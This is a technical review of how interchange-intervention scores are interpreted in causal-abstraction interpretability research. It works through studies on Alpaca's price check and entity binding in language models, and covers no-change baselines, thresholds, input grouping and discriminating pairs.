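The aligned coordinates could score high for "left equality" by holding the equality itself, or by holding both w and x, with the comparison made later. To check, the team kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside those coordinates to find the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 50% or 51%, so the coordinates do not seem to hold the object's identity.

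The same check had a different result on the negation task for BERT. In layer 9, with 256 coordinates per variable, an algorithm that stored the relation between the two differing words and the presence of "not" scored 100%, as did one that stored only the relation. A third, which stored the identity of one word, scored 96%. Inside the coordinates for the relation, word identity scored 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that what looked like a relation was really a "data structure" holding two words. The perfect score for the relation therefore did not mean that the network had already worked it out.

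### Price tagging in Alpaca

Also in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* moved from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The team tested several open models of the time on mathematics, logic, question answering and code, but mostly struggled to find multi-step tasks that the models could do well.

They settled on a price check. The prompt gives a lower and an upper bound in dollars, followed by an amount, and asks the model to say yes only if the amount lies between the bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

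| Algorithm | Variable tested | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 90% | about 50% | 40 points |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is the amount below the upper bound? | 86% | about 50% | 36 points |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | about 60% | 10 points |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds together | 72% | about 60% | 12 points |

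"Midpoint distance" calculates how far the amount is from the interval's midpoint and outputs yes if that distance is at most half the interval's width. "Bracket identity" keeps the interval unchanged until the last step, where it makes the whole comparison.

The search used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The team applied it at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, to one token at a time. (A token is a word, or part of a word or number.) They searched the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and the token just before the amount as a control. Each score in the table is the best across all these layers and tokens and three runs, measured on 1,000 swaps that the search had not used.

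The two boundary algorithms scored at least 14 points higher than the other two, and the gap grows to at least 24 points when each score is measured from its random-rotation baseline. A random rotation should not pick out any particular variable, so its score shows how much agreement to expect without finding one. This baseline was higher for the two lower-scoring algorithms, probably because their swaps change the correct answer less often. The paper's heatmaps use a similar adjustment, in which the random rotation counts as zero and Alpaca's 85% task accuracy counts as one. On that scale, the boundary algorithms score about 1.14 and 1.03, and the other two about 0.40 and 0.48. Scores can exceed 1 because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state than the one it was in.

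*Interpretability at Scale* concludes that Alpaca uses the two boundary checks. It also notes that the boundary algorithms' high scores were concentrated around layer 10 near the end of the amount, and then in later layers at the last token, as if the network had computed the result of each check and copied it forward. The other two algorithms had middling scores nearly everywhere.

The paper gives no separate results on discriminating pairs here either, but its example of a swap is a discriminating pair. The base has the interval 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50. The source has the interval 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. Without a swap, the correct answer to both is no.

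- Left boundary: the source amount is above its lower bound, and the base amount is below its upper bound, so the output should become yes.
- Midpoint distance: the midpoint becomes 6.00, which is 4.50 from the base amount. Half the width is only 2.50, so the output should stay no.
- Bracket identity: 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50, so the output should stay no.

This swap distinguishes "left boundary" from the two losing algorithms, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. That requires base and source intervals of different widths. For example, if the source interval is 4.50 to 7.50, and the base has the amount 4.00 and the interval 2.50 to 7.50, the answer after the swap should be yes under "midpoint distance" and no under "bracket identity". The scores of these two algorithms are only 2 points apart, and without results on such pairs we can't say whether one describes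 Alpaca better than the other.

The 4-point difference between the boundary algorithms is no reason to prefer "left boundary". As in the equality task, the two algorithms imply the same output whenever we swap the variable they share. The team attributes the lower score to the extra difficulty of aligning two variables at once. They gave no margin of error for any of the four scores and generated a separate set of swaps for each algorithm.

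### How much does the Alpaca result rule out?

The team repeated the search on a randomly initialized network of the same size, which could not do the task. Alignments in its first layer scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. A score around 70% is therefore weak evidence for any of the four algorithms. The random network's alignments fell to 0% when the team changed the prompts.

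For Alpaca itself, the boundary alignments scored about the same after similar changes. "Left boundary" scored 94% with a fixed interval, and 95% when the team tested the same rotation on an interval it had not been trained on. "Left and right boundary" stayed at 83% both when random sentences came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These results show that the winning alignments are stable, which is stronger support than a single high score. But the team did not run the same checks on the losing algorithms, so the results add nothing to the comparison with them.

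The choice of locations also limits what we can conclude from the low scores. Apart from the control token, the search covered only tokens from the amount onward, and the interval comes before the amount in the prompt. If we instead swapped the states of all the tokens that spell out the interval, before the first layer processed them, Alpaca would be processing the source's interval with the base's amount. Its output would then match "bracket identity" about as often as it gets the task right. The score of 72% therefore means that, although Alpaca must take in the interval somewhere, the search found no single later token holding it in a form that can be swapped reliably.

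The first-object algorithm in the equality task would likewise score 100% if we aligned its variable with the part of the input that contains w.

### Retrieving linked entities from a list

In both 2023 contests, the rivals often implied the same output after a swap. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed their inputs to avoid this. They studied how language models answer questions about a list such as

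Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

The model has to link each person to a food or drink and retrieve the right one. Earlier studies, some of which used lists of only two or three groups, had found that models do this by position. The model identifies that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves that group's item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional account with two others. In the lexical account, the model carries forward the name in the question and retrieves the item linked to it. In the reflexive account, the model has already found a pointer to the answer and follows it back to the word in the list.

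Take the list above as the base. The source is a rearranged list:

Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The team copied the network's whole state at the last token from the source run into the base run. No learned rotation is involved, so a flexible search cannot favor one account. Each account implies a different answer:

| Account | What the swap carries over | Implied answer on the base |
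|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | nothing | tea |

Every swap in this test is therefore a discriminating pair for all three accounts, and a swap with no effect supports none of them. The team applied the test to nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. With 20 groups in the list, the answers of the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma, matched the positional account when the swapped position was near the start or end. In the middle, the positional account was right only about 20% of the time. Many of the remaining answers were those predicted by the lexical or reflexive account, and most of the others came from groups close to the swapped position.

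If the model answers "pie", the swap may have carried over the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To find out, the team changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the base list. The model did not answer "cod" when they swapped at the chosen layer, but it did when they swapped one layer later. The chosen layer therefore seems to hold a pointer, which cannot retrieve a word missing from the base list, and the next layer seems to hold the answer.

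### Scoring the mixture

None of the three accounts was enough by itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them into one algorithm. For each group i in the list, it computes a score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R),

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive accounts point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on i_P, so it also gives some weight to neighboring groups. Its width σ depends on the position and can be larger in the middle of the list. The other two terms add weight to a single group each. The algorithm then turns the scores into probabilities for the possible answers.

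The team compared the mixture with its rivals using Jensen–Shannon similarity instead of IIA, because these algorithms predict probabilities. The similarity is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. They performed 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the network's probabilities within each combination. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing.

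These are the Gemma model's scores on a task in which each group names a musician, a style and an instrument. The columns show which of the three the question asks for.

| Algorithm | First entity | Second entity | Third entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mixture without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mixture without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
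| Positional term only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional account, all probability on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that models mix all three mechanisms, and that the purely positional account fails on longer lists. They emphasize the gap in average scores, 0.95 for the mixed account and 0.44 for the positional one. The positional account even scored lower than a baseline that gives every group the same probability regardless of the swap.

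Part of this gap comes from how the researchers specified the rival. It puts all its probability on one group, so it is penalized heavily whenever the network spreads probability over several. Letting the positional account spread its probability too raises its average to 0.76 and shrinks the gap from about 51 points to 19. The mixture also has 44 adjustable numbers, while the bell curve alone has four and the one-group version has none. The mixture was tested on combinations not used for fitting, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain its higher score, but much of its lead over the one-group version comes from being able to spread probability over several groups.

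The reporting is more complete than in the 2023 contests. All the confidence intervals are below 0.02, and the interval for the full mixture is below 0.002. The team included an equal-probability baseline and an approximate ceiling of 0.96 to 0.98, which they computed by replacing the bell curve with the pattern they had measured in the network. They repeated the scoring on another task and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the full mixture scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The one-group positional account scored 0.51 to 0.57 on Qwen, which was better than on Gemma but about the same as giving every group equal probability.

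The table also shows a near-tie when the question asks for the first entity, where removing the lexical term lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.94. The paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that depends on which distribution comes first. The full mixture does better in one direction, at 0.22 against 0.39 for the version without the lexical term, and very slightly worse in the other, at 0.31 against 0.30.

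There is reason to expect a tie in this case because a language model reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", its state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", so if the question mentions tea and asks who loves it, the model cannot find Tim by looking for a name already linked to tea. The lexical term therefore contributes almost nothing, and the simpler algorithm, which omits it, scores almost as well. When the question asks for the third entity, the lexical term can contribute, and removing it lowers the score by 19 points.

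The abstract describes the result as 95% agreement. This score compares average probabilities over 150 swaps, so errors on individual swaps can cancel, and a score of 95% doesn't mean that the mixture predicts 95% of individual answers.

The positional account also fails unevenly, describing the network well at both ends of the list but less well in the middle. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) recovered this split by sorting inputs according to which swaps succeed. Their paper, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, is also the source of the running logic task.

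## What does an intermediate score mean, and where should the threshold lie?

The positional account of entity retrieval fits the ends of a list and the middle so differently that its average score describes neither. Other intermediate scores may also average over cases where an algorithm fits well and cases where it fits poorly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret an alignment for which 70% of swaps succeed. The algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be "a completely misleading explanation".

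To interpret an intermediate score or set a threshold, we need to know, besides the percentage itself, how high a useless alignment would score, how high a perfect one could score, and whether the failures are concentrated on particular inputs.

### The score of a part that does nothing

Suppose the network built for algorithm A has an extra hidden unit D that the output unit ignores, and someone claims that D corresponds to the variable a. Swapping D's state never changes the network's output, so the output matches algorithm A's prediction whenever the algorithm also implies no change.

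After a swap, algorithm A outputs (a on the source) OR (o3 on the base). This differs from its ordinary answer only if o3 is 0 on the base and a differs between base and source:

- The bases (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) have a = 0. Two of the eight sources have a = 1, so 3 × 2 = 6 swaps should change the output to 1.
- The base (1,1,0) has a = 1. Six sources have a = 0, so 6 swaps should change the output to 0.

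D fails on these 12 swaps and matches on the other 52, so its IIA is 52/64, or 81.25%, which is the no-change baseline for the claim. For the claim that a unit plays the role of b in algorithm B, 16 swaps should change the output, so the baseline is 48/64, or 75%.

We can rescale IIA so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect match becomes 1:

rescaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

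| Claim about the network built for A | Baseline | IIA | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays a | 81.25% | 81.25% | 0 |
| P plays a | 81.25% | 100% | 1 |
| P plays b | 75% | 68.75% | −0.25 |

The false claim that P plays b scored a respectable-looking 68.75%, but a disconnected unit would have scored higher. Algorithm B implies that the output should change on 16 swaps. Swapping P changes the network's output on 12, but only 4 of those are among the 16.

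The baseline is much lower for tasks with many possible answers. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Swapping a part that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers should leave the answer unchanged only when that sum is the same in base and source, which happens for 6.7% of pairs. In their second task, evaluating short true-or-false expressions, the baseline for most variables is about 75%. An IIA of 80% is therefore strong evidence in the addition task and weak evidence in the logic task.

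Rescaling doesn't penalize an algorithm for being uninformative. One of the algorithms for the addition task has a single intermediate variable, which holds the final answer. It scored 100% at every layer, which rescales to 1, because the aligned part of the network was large enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, since it fits perfectly but leaves the network a black box.

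### The ceiling set by task errors

A network that makes mistakes will usually fail to match an error-free algorithm on some swaps, even if the algorithm describes its steps well. Researchers often treat the network's task accuracy as a rough ceiling on the score. We can check this rule on two faulty versions of the network built for A, each of which answers seven of the eight inputs correctly (87.5%).

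In the first case, a fault outside P makes the network output 0 on the base input (0,0,1), whatever the state of P. All eight swaps with this base fail, so the IIA is 56/64, or 87.5%, the same as the task accuracy.

In the second, the fault is in P, which outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, so the network gives the wrong answer on (1,1,0). When this input is the source, it passes on a 0 instead of a 1, which causes four failures. When it is the base, a state from any other source corrects the mistake. The IIA is 60/64, or 93.75%, which is higher than the task accuracy. This may also be why the IIA of the boundary algorithms exceeded Alpaca's 85% accuracy.

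Li and colleagues deal with the ceiling by discarding every input that the network gets wrong, so that the remaining failures are due to the algorithm or the alignment. This can hide a real fault. If we discard (1,1,0) from the second network, all 49 remaining swaps match, so P scores 100% as a. But P computes o1 AND o2 AND o3, and the discarded input is the only one that shows the difference. Filtering matters little for a network with 99.7% accuracy, as in their logic task, and more for one that gets 15% of its inputs wrong.

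### Where the cut-offs come from

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Certifying an explanation at one of these levels means showing, with a stated confidence, that its true average score is at least that high (a later section covers the stopping rules). Pîslar and colleagues use 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Neither paper gives a reason for its values, which seem to be conventional round numbers.

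Méloux and colleagues chose their error cut-offs (at most 0.10 for a correct explanation, at least 0.15 for a broken one) after computing each metric's errors on their benchmark. They then graded the metrics on the same benchmark, so the cut-offs have not been tested independently.

A cut-off of 0.10 would also accept some clearly wrong explanations. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues wrote a false explanation of the transformer that ranks numbers. It gives the first number the highest rank whenever that number is the smallest. In a list of 15 different numbers this happens one time in 15, so an exact-match score would give the explanation an error of about 7%. They could still distinguish it from the correct explanation by comparing the two sets of scores, which took about 2.5 interventions per number in the list.

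### How the threshold changes the list of survivors

Asiaee's first experiment scored several explanations of one network, which recognizes handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. Each explanation is a smaller copy of the network that keeps only some of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. Some copies drop the units that vary least, some merge units with fitted formulas, and some drop units at random. In each test, every remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. The test then compared the predicted digits, so the score is a form of IIA.

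| How the copy was made | Units kept | Score | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the least variable | 256 | 0.990 | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Merging | 256 | 0.984 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merging | 128 | 0.956 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropping at random | 256 | 0.954 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merging | 64 | 0.929 | Yes | No | No |
| Dropping the least variable | 128 | 0.917 | Yes | No | No |
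| Dropping the least variable | 64 | 0.633 | No | No | No |

Six copies pass at a threshold of 0.90, four at 0.95, and at most one at 0.99. The third and fourth rows differ by 0.002, but a threshold of 0.955 would accept one and reject the other. Surprisingly, a copy can lose half its units at random and still pass at 0.95. Swapping a tenth of the units may rarely change the predicted digit. If so, the no-change baseline is high, and any copy that classifies ordinary images well will pass.

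The choice of threshold would also have changed the result for Alpaca. Only the "left boundary" algorithm passes at 0.90, "left and right boundary" also passes at 0.85, and all four pass at 0.70.

The same raw cut-off is harder to reach for some variables than for others. An IIA of 90% gives a rescaled score of 0.47 for the claim that a unit plays a, and 0.60 for the claim that it plays b. If only 5% of swaps should change the output, a part that does nothing scores 95%. It therefore makes more sense to set the threshold on the rescaled score, before seeing the results. How high it should be depends on the use. Someone choosing which algorithm to study next can accept more failures than someone who plans to predict the network's behavior from the algorithm alone.

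### One average, two groups of inputs

A rescaled score of 0.5 could come from an alignment that fails half the time on every kind of input, or from one that works on some inputs and fails on the rest. Because every swap involves two inputs, the share of successful swaps can be much lower than the share of inputs on which the alignment works. If swaps succeed only when both inputs come from a particular half of the inputs, and always succeed then, only a quarter of all swaps succeed.

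The method of Li and colleagues looks for such groups:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or another search.
3. Swap in both directions between every two inputs in a sample, and link the two if both swaps succeed. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, set it aside, and repeat on the rest.
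4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The earliest studies required every pair in a group to be linked, but the 98% rule allows a few unlinked pairs. Finding the largest such group is impractical in a big sample, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked.

The running task shows how this can reveal a missing variable. Suppose a unit R holds o3, and somebody claims that it plays y, the final answer. After a swap, the network outputs (a on the base) OR (o3 on the source), but the claim implies (a on the source) OR (o3 on the source). These differ on 12 of the 64 swaps, so the IIA is again 81.25%. If we link the eight inputs:

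- the six inputs with a = 0 are all linked to each other, because y equals o3 on all of them
- (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), where a = 1, are linked to each other
- the only links between these groups join (1,1,1) to the three inputs that have a = 0 and o3 = 1.

The largest fully linked group contains exactly the inputs with a = 0. The split shows that the claim leaves out a.

### The logic task in a trained network

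Li and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, which they trained on the same logical rule. Each input is a row of six tokens, and the three features record whether certain tokens match. For example, o3 is true if the second and fourth tokens are the same.

They deliberately started with an algorithm that had no variables between the features and the answer y. DAS found a location in layer 7 where swapping a single coordinate gave an IIA of about 0.78. When they linked the inputs, o1 AND o2 was false for those in the main group and true for the rest. They therefore added the variable a = o1 AND o2 to the algorithm, and DAS found a near-perfect alignment for a at a later token in the same layer. A weaker alignment for a, in layer 5, split the inputs again by whether o1 is true. From this they conclude that the network uses algorithm A rather than algorithm B.

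The first split does not support this conclusion by itself. A separate search showed that the location holds o3. If we replace o3 with a new value, A outputs (o1 AND o2) OR new o3, and B outputs (o1 OR new o3) AND (o2 OR new o3). These two outputs are always equal, so a network that carried out B would split the inputs in the same way.

The near-perfect alignment for the variable a is better evidence, because B never computes o1 AND o2. But the paper gives no alignment results for B's variables, b and c, so we don't know how well B would have scored.

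### Entity binding and factual recall

The second test again concerned the positional account of entity retrieval. The prompts listed ten groups, such as a person filling a cup with beer, and asked about one of them. Li and colleagues used a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters and swapped its whole state at the last token in layer 15. Among 512 prompts, 24% of the pairs were linked. The main group of prompts consisted mostly of those asking about the first three positions or the last one, and the rest asked about the fourth to the ninth.

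An account that works well on part of the data can still score only 24% overall. If the prompts are spread evenly over the ten positions, and swaps succeed only among these four, 16% of all pairs will be linked. The remaining 8 percentage points must come from other successful swaps, such as those between two prompts that ask about the same middle position.

For the third test, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, sentences such as "People in Paris speak". They used a version of DAS with two goals to look for a part of the model's state that holds a city's language. A swap should change the language to the source city's and leave the model's answers about other attributes, such as continent and time zone, unchanged. IIA was only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of the pairs were linked. The search then found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and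 another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%.

This 98% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Two English-speaking cities have the same language, so a swap between them should change nothing, and a part that does nothing would score 100%. Li and colleagues describe these groups as regions where the representation is "highly faithful", but they also conclude that it does not represent language in general. They think that training the part not to affect other attributes made it lose the information needed for swaps between languages. The groups help explain the failure, but they don't show that the alignment works for English and Spanish.

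### Combining simple models

Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different algorithms, instead of describing where one algorithm works. They were motivated by the middle layers of the network that adds X, Y and Z. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, but by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In between, no algorithm except the trivial one fitted well. Of the partial sums, X + Y fitted best, probably because the model does not yet have access to Z when it processes Y.

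A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and compute the total in one step otherwise. Inputs that no informative algorithm can explain go to the trivial model.

This creates a trade-off. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but explains nothing, while assigning them all to one detailed algorithm makes a strong claim that may often be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. To build one:

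1. For each algorithm, swap in both directions between every two inputs and give the pair a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. For each algorithm, start with the inputs that have the most links and keep adding inputs as long as the average weight within the group stays above the chosen threshold.
3. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with those that remain.

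In both tasks, combined models explained more inputs than single ones at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, and the advantage disappeared at 0.8. The true-or-false task has 64 possible inputs of the form OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y)), where each OP is "not" or nothing and B is "and" or "or". At an IIA of 100%, single algorithms explained at most 50% of the inputs, while some pairs explained 75% and one pair explained 88%.

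A threshold of 0.8 no longer separated the rivals, because every model explained all 64 inputs. Passing at that level is modest evidence for a model. Swapping X, for example, should change the answer only a quarter of the time, so a part that does nothing scores 75%, just below the threshold.

### Does choosing the inputs afterwards inflate the score?

Choosing inputs after seeing which swaps succeed raises the score on those inputs. Li and colleagues' search accepts only groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, so an IIA of about 98% inside a group follows from the search rule. Whether the group is a discovery depends on its size, what its members have in common, and whether the pattern holds for new inputs.

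A large group is unlikely to arise by chance. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked at random, the expected number of fully linked groups of ten would be about 4 in 100 million.

Selection is a more serious problem for the combined models. Suppose an aligned part has no effect on the output of the network for true-or-false expressions. We can still assign the 32 inputs for which OP2(X) is true to the algorithm that stores OP2(X). Swaps among these inputs should change nothing, so they all match, and the algorithm "explains" 50% of the inputs at an IIA of 100%. Of the remaining 32 inputs, 16 have "not" as OP2, and assigning these to the algorithm that stores OP2 raises the total to 75%. Pîslar and colleagues report the same figures for single algorithms and for this pair, so neither figure is evidence that the algorithms describe the network. The 88% for their best pair is higher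 than two such useless parts could reach with one group each.

Pîslar and colleagues chose and scored their groups on the same swaps, which covered every possible input, so no new inputs were left to test. A short rule for which inputs belong to which group would have helped, but they give only the sizes of the groups.

The classifiers of Li and colleagues are a better answer, because they assign new inputs to groups without seeing how the swaps turn out. For entity binding, a simple rule based on the position in the question gave an IIA of 90% in the predicted group, with 81% of pairs linked. A classifier using features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the network's internal state raised these to 98% and 97%. The split therefore holds beyond the original 512 prompts, although the new prompts came from the same template. The position rule is easier to understand but leaves more failures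 unexplained.

For factual recall, a similar classifier reproduced the groups with 90% accuracy. But this shows only that it can recognize which cities are English-speaking or Spanish-speaking. A classifier can confirm that a group is real, but not that the algorithm explains anything within it. For that we need the no-change baseline inside each group, which we can work out for these tasks if the inputs are evenly spread:

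| Group | Baseline inside the group | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, o1 AND o2 false | 50% | The answer equals o3, which is true half the time |
| Logic task, o1 AND o2 true | 100% | The answer is always true |
| Entity binding, four edge positions | 25% | A quarter of pairs ask about the same position |
| Factual recall, English-speaking cities | 100% | Every city has the same language |

High scores in the first and third groups are evidence that the aligned part carries the variable. In the other two groups, a disconnected unit would match even a perfect score.

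## How do the chosen interventions and inputs change which algorithm wins?

Swaps between two English-speaking cities cannot distinguish a part of the network that carries the language from a part that does nothing. Poorly chosen tests cause a similar problem when we compare two algorithms. If both algorithms predict the same output on most of the tests, their scores will be close even when one of them is wrong.

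Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, so each researcher has to decide which inputs to draw, which variables to swap and how many to swap at once. Two researchers who decide differently can rank the same algorithms in opposite orders on the same network.

### The gap between two scores

Suppose we test two algorithms, H1 and H2, with the same swaps of the same part of a network. Each swap produces one network output, which we compare with each algorithm's prediction. If the predictions are the same, the swap adds the same amount to both scores. If they differ, the swap is a discriminating pair, and at most one prediction can match the output.

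Let d be the share of discriminating pairs. Let m1 and m2 be the shares of those pairs on which H1 and H2 match the network, and let r be the share of the other pairs on which both match. The two scores are then

IIA(H1) = d × m1 + (1 − d) × r

IIA(H2) = d × m2 + (1 − d) × r

and subtracting one from the other gives

IIA(H1) − IIA(H2) = d × (m1 − m2).

In the network built for algorithm A, 20 of the 64 pairs discriminate between "P plays a" and "P plays b". The first claim matches on all 20 and the second on none, so the gap is 20/64 × (1 − 0), or 31.25 points. This equals the difference between their scores of 100% and 68.75%.

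The gap between the two scores can't be larger than d, the fraction of pairs on which the algorithms disagree. If they disagree on only 3% of the pairs, their scores will be within 3 points of each other, even if one algorithm is wrong on all of those pairs.

A near-tie can therefore arise either because d is small, so few of the tests could have separated the rivals, or because m1 and m2 are about equal, so the rivals did about equally well on the tests that could. We learn little about the network from the first kind of near-tie and more from the second. If the outputs are true or false, exactly one rival matches the network on each discriminating pair, so when m1 and m2 are equal, each rival is wrong on half of those pairs and neither describes the network well there. We can't tell from the two overall scores which kind of near-tie has occurred.

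Because d depends only on the algorithms' predictions, a researcher can run both algorithms on the planned pairs and calculate the largest possible gap between their scores before running the network. The researcher can also run the network on only the discriminating pairs, then multiply the difference in accuracy by d to get the gap in the full scores.

### When the rivals use different alignments

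The derivation relies on r being the same for both algorithms, which is true only if a single network output serves for both comparisons. If H1 uses part P and H2 uses part Q, the researcher has to run the network twice, with a different swap each time. The network's outputs may then differ even on pairs where the algorithms make the same prediction. The gap becomes

d × (m1 − m2) + (1 − d) × (r1 − r2),

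and the second term can be large. For example, "P plays a" scores 100% on the network built for A, while "D plays a" scores 81.25% if D is a disconnected unit. Both claims use algorithm A, so they always make the same prediction and d is zero. The whole gap of 18.75 points comes from the alignment.

In most of the comparisons described earlier, the two algorithms have different alignments because DAS learned a separate rotation for each. The gap between their scores therefore mixes differences between the algorithms with differences between the alignments. Scoring both algorithms at P and then both at Q is one way to separate these. The simple identity holds in each case, although the algorithm that wins at P may lose at Q.

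### Skewed inputs in the running task

So far, all eight inputs of the running task have been equally common. Suppose instead that the guard presses the button 90% of the time, so o3 is usually true, while o1 and o2 are each true half the time. We draw the base and the source independently from this new distribution and test the network built for A.

| Base inputs | Share of bases | Sources on which the predictions differ | Share of all pairs |
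|---|---|---|---|
| o3 = 1 | 90% | b is false: 5% | 4.5% |
| o3 = 0, o2 = 1 | 5% | a and b differ: 70% | 3.5% |
| o3 = 0, o2 = 0 | 5% | a is true: 25% | 1.25% |

Only 9.25% of the pairs discriminate between the two algorithms, down from 31.25%. Algorithm A still scores 100%, but the false claim that P plays b now scores 90.75%. On the discriminating pairs alone, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, as before.

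The no-change baseline also rises. When the guard has pressed the button, the door opens whatever the value of a, so swapping a should change the output on only 3.75% of pairs. A disconnected unit therefore scores 96.25% for the claim that it plays a. For the claim that a unit plays b, the baseline is 93%, so B's 90.75% is again lower than the score of a unit with no effect. A threshold of 0.90 would accept the true claim, the false claim and the disconnected unit.

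B's score of 90.75% correctly measures how often B predicts the result of a swap when inputs follow this distribution, but it is a poor guide to whether the network computes a or b. Researchers who draw test inputs from ordinary data can easily end up with a skew like this without intending it.

The choice of variables has the same effect. Suppose half the tests swap P and the other half swap the input o3, with all eight inputs equally common again. A and B always predict the same output when o3 changes, and the network matches both. B's score then rises from 68.75% to about 84.4%, and the gap halves to 15.6 points. Adding tests that every plausible algorithm passes raises the scores and brings them closer together.

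### A network on which the winner changes

In the network built for A, the false claim can score almost as high as the true one, but not higher. If neither claim is true, the choice of inputs can determine which scores higher.

Consider a third network for the same task. Its hidden unit P simply copies o1, and the output unit outputs 1 when P + o2 + 2·o3 reaches 2. It gives the right answer on all eight inputs, but P plays neither a nor b. After a swap, the network outputs (o1 on the source AND o2 on the base) OR (o3 on the base). The scores of the two false claims depend on how often o3 is true:

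| How often o3 is true | "P plays a" | "P plays b" | Discriminating pairs | "P plays a" on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 93.25% | 29.25% | 23% |
| One third | 83.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 81.25% | 31.25% | 60% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 93.25% | 9.25% | 73% |

B wins by almost 16 points when the guard rarely presses the button, and A wins when the guard presses it half the time or more. When o3 is true on a third of the inputs, the claims tie exactly because each is right on half of the pairs that discriminate between them, which are a third of all pairs. More tests of the same kind would only confirm the tie, but sorting the discriminating pairs by the base's o2 and o3 values would show that each claim fails systematically.

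When o3 is true 90% of the time, the false claim "P plays a" still scores 97.5% accuracy, which most readers would take as strong support. It fails on 27% of the pairs that could distinguish it from its rival.

### Errors that rarely show

Discriminating pairs may also be scarce because two explanations differ only in an unusual case. Méloux and colleagues measured how the number of tests grows as such a case becomes rarer. They compiled their number-ranking transformer for nine list lengths from 2 to 15.

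The false explanation from the previous section fails only when the first number is the smallest. If the numbers are all different and in random order, this happens in one in L lists on average, where L is the list length.

The compiled transformer follows the correct explanation exactly, so on ordinary lists of L numbers, the gap between the two explanations under an exact-match score is 1/L. The gap is 50 points for lists of two numbers, 10 points for lists of ten and 6.7 points for lists of 15. The false explanation contains the same mistake at every length, but its score rises from 50% to 93% as the lists get longer.

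In this experiment, Méloux and colleagues scored the explanations with four versions of their Causal Abstraction Error instead of IIA. They used versions with and without the test of unmapped parts, and repeated each measurement 100 times. For all four versions, the number of interventions needed to detect the false explanation 95% of the time grew in proportion to the length of the list. They calculate that this number is about 2.5 times the length, or roughly 5 interventions for the shortest lists and 38 for the longest. The transformers also grew with the lists, but the number of interventions needed tracked how rare the error was.

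The pattern arises because n random tests all miss an error with probability (1 − d)^n, where d is the share of tests that can reveal it. This probability falls below 5% when n is about 3/d, which is slightly more than the figure Méloux and colleagues give. In the running task, 8 random swaps give a 95% chance of including a discriminating pair when all inputs are equally common, but 31 are needed when o3 is true 90% of the time.

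In a compiled network, one discriminating test can be enough to choose between rivals, because the correct explanation never fails. In a trained network, swaps also fail for reasons besides a wrong explanation, so a researcher needs enough discriminating tests to see which rival fails more often.

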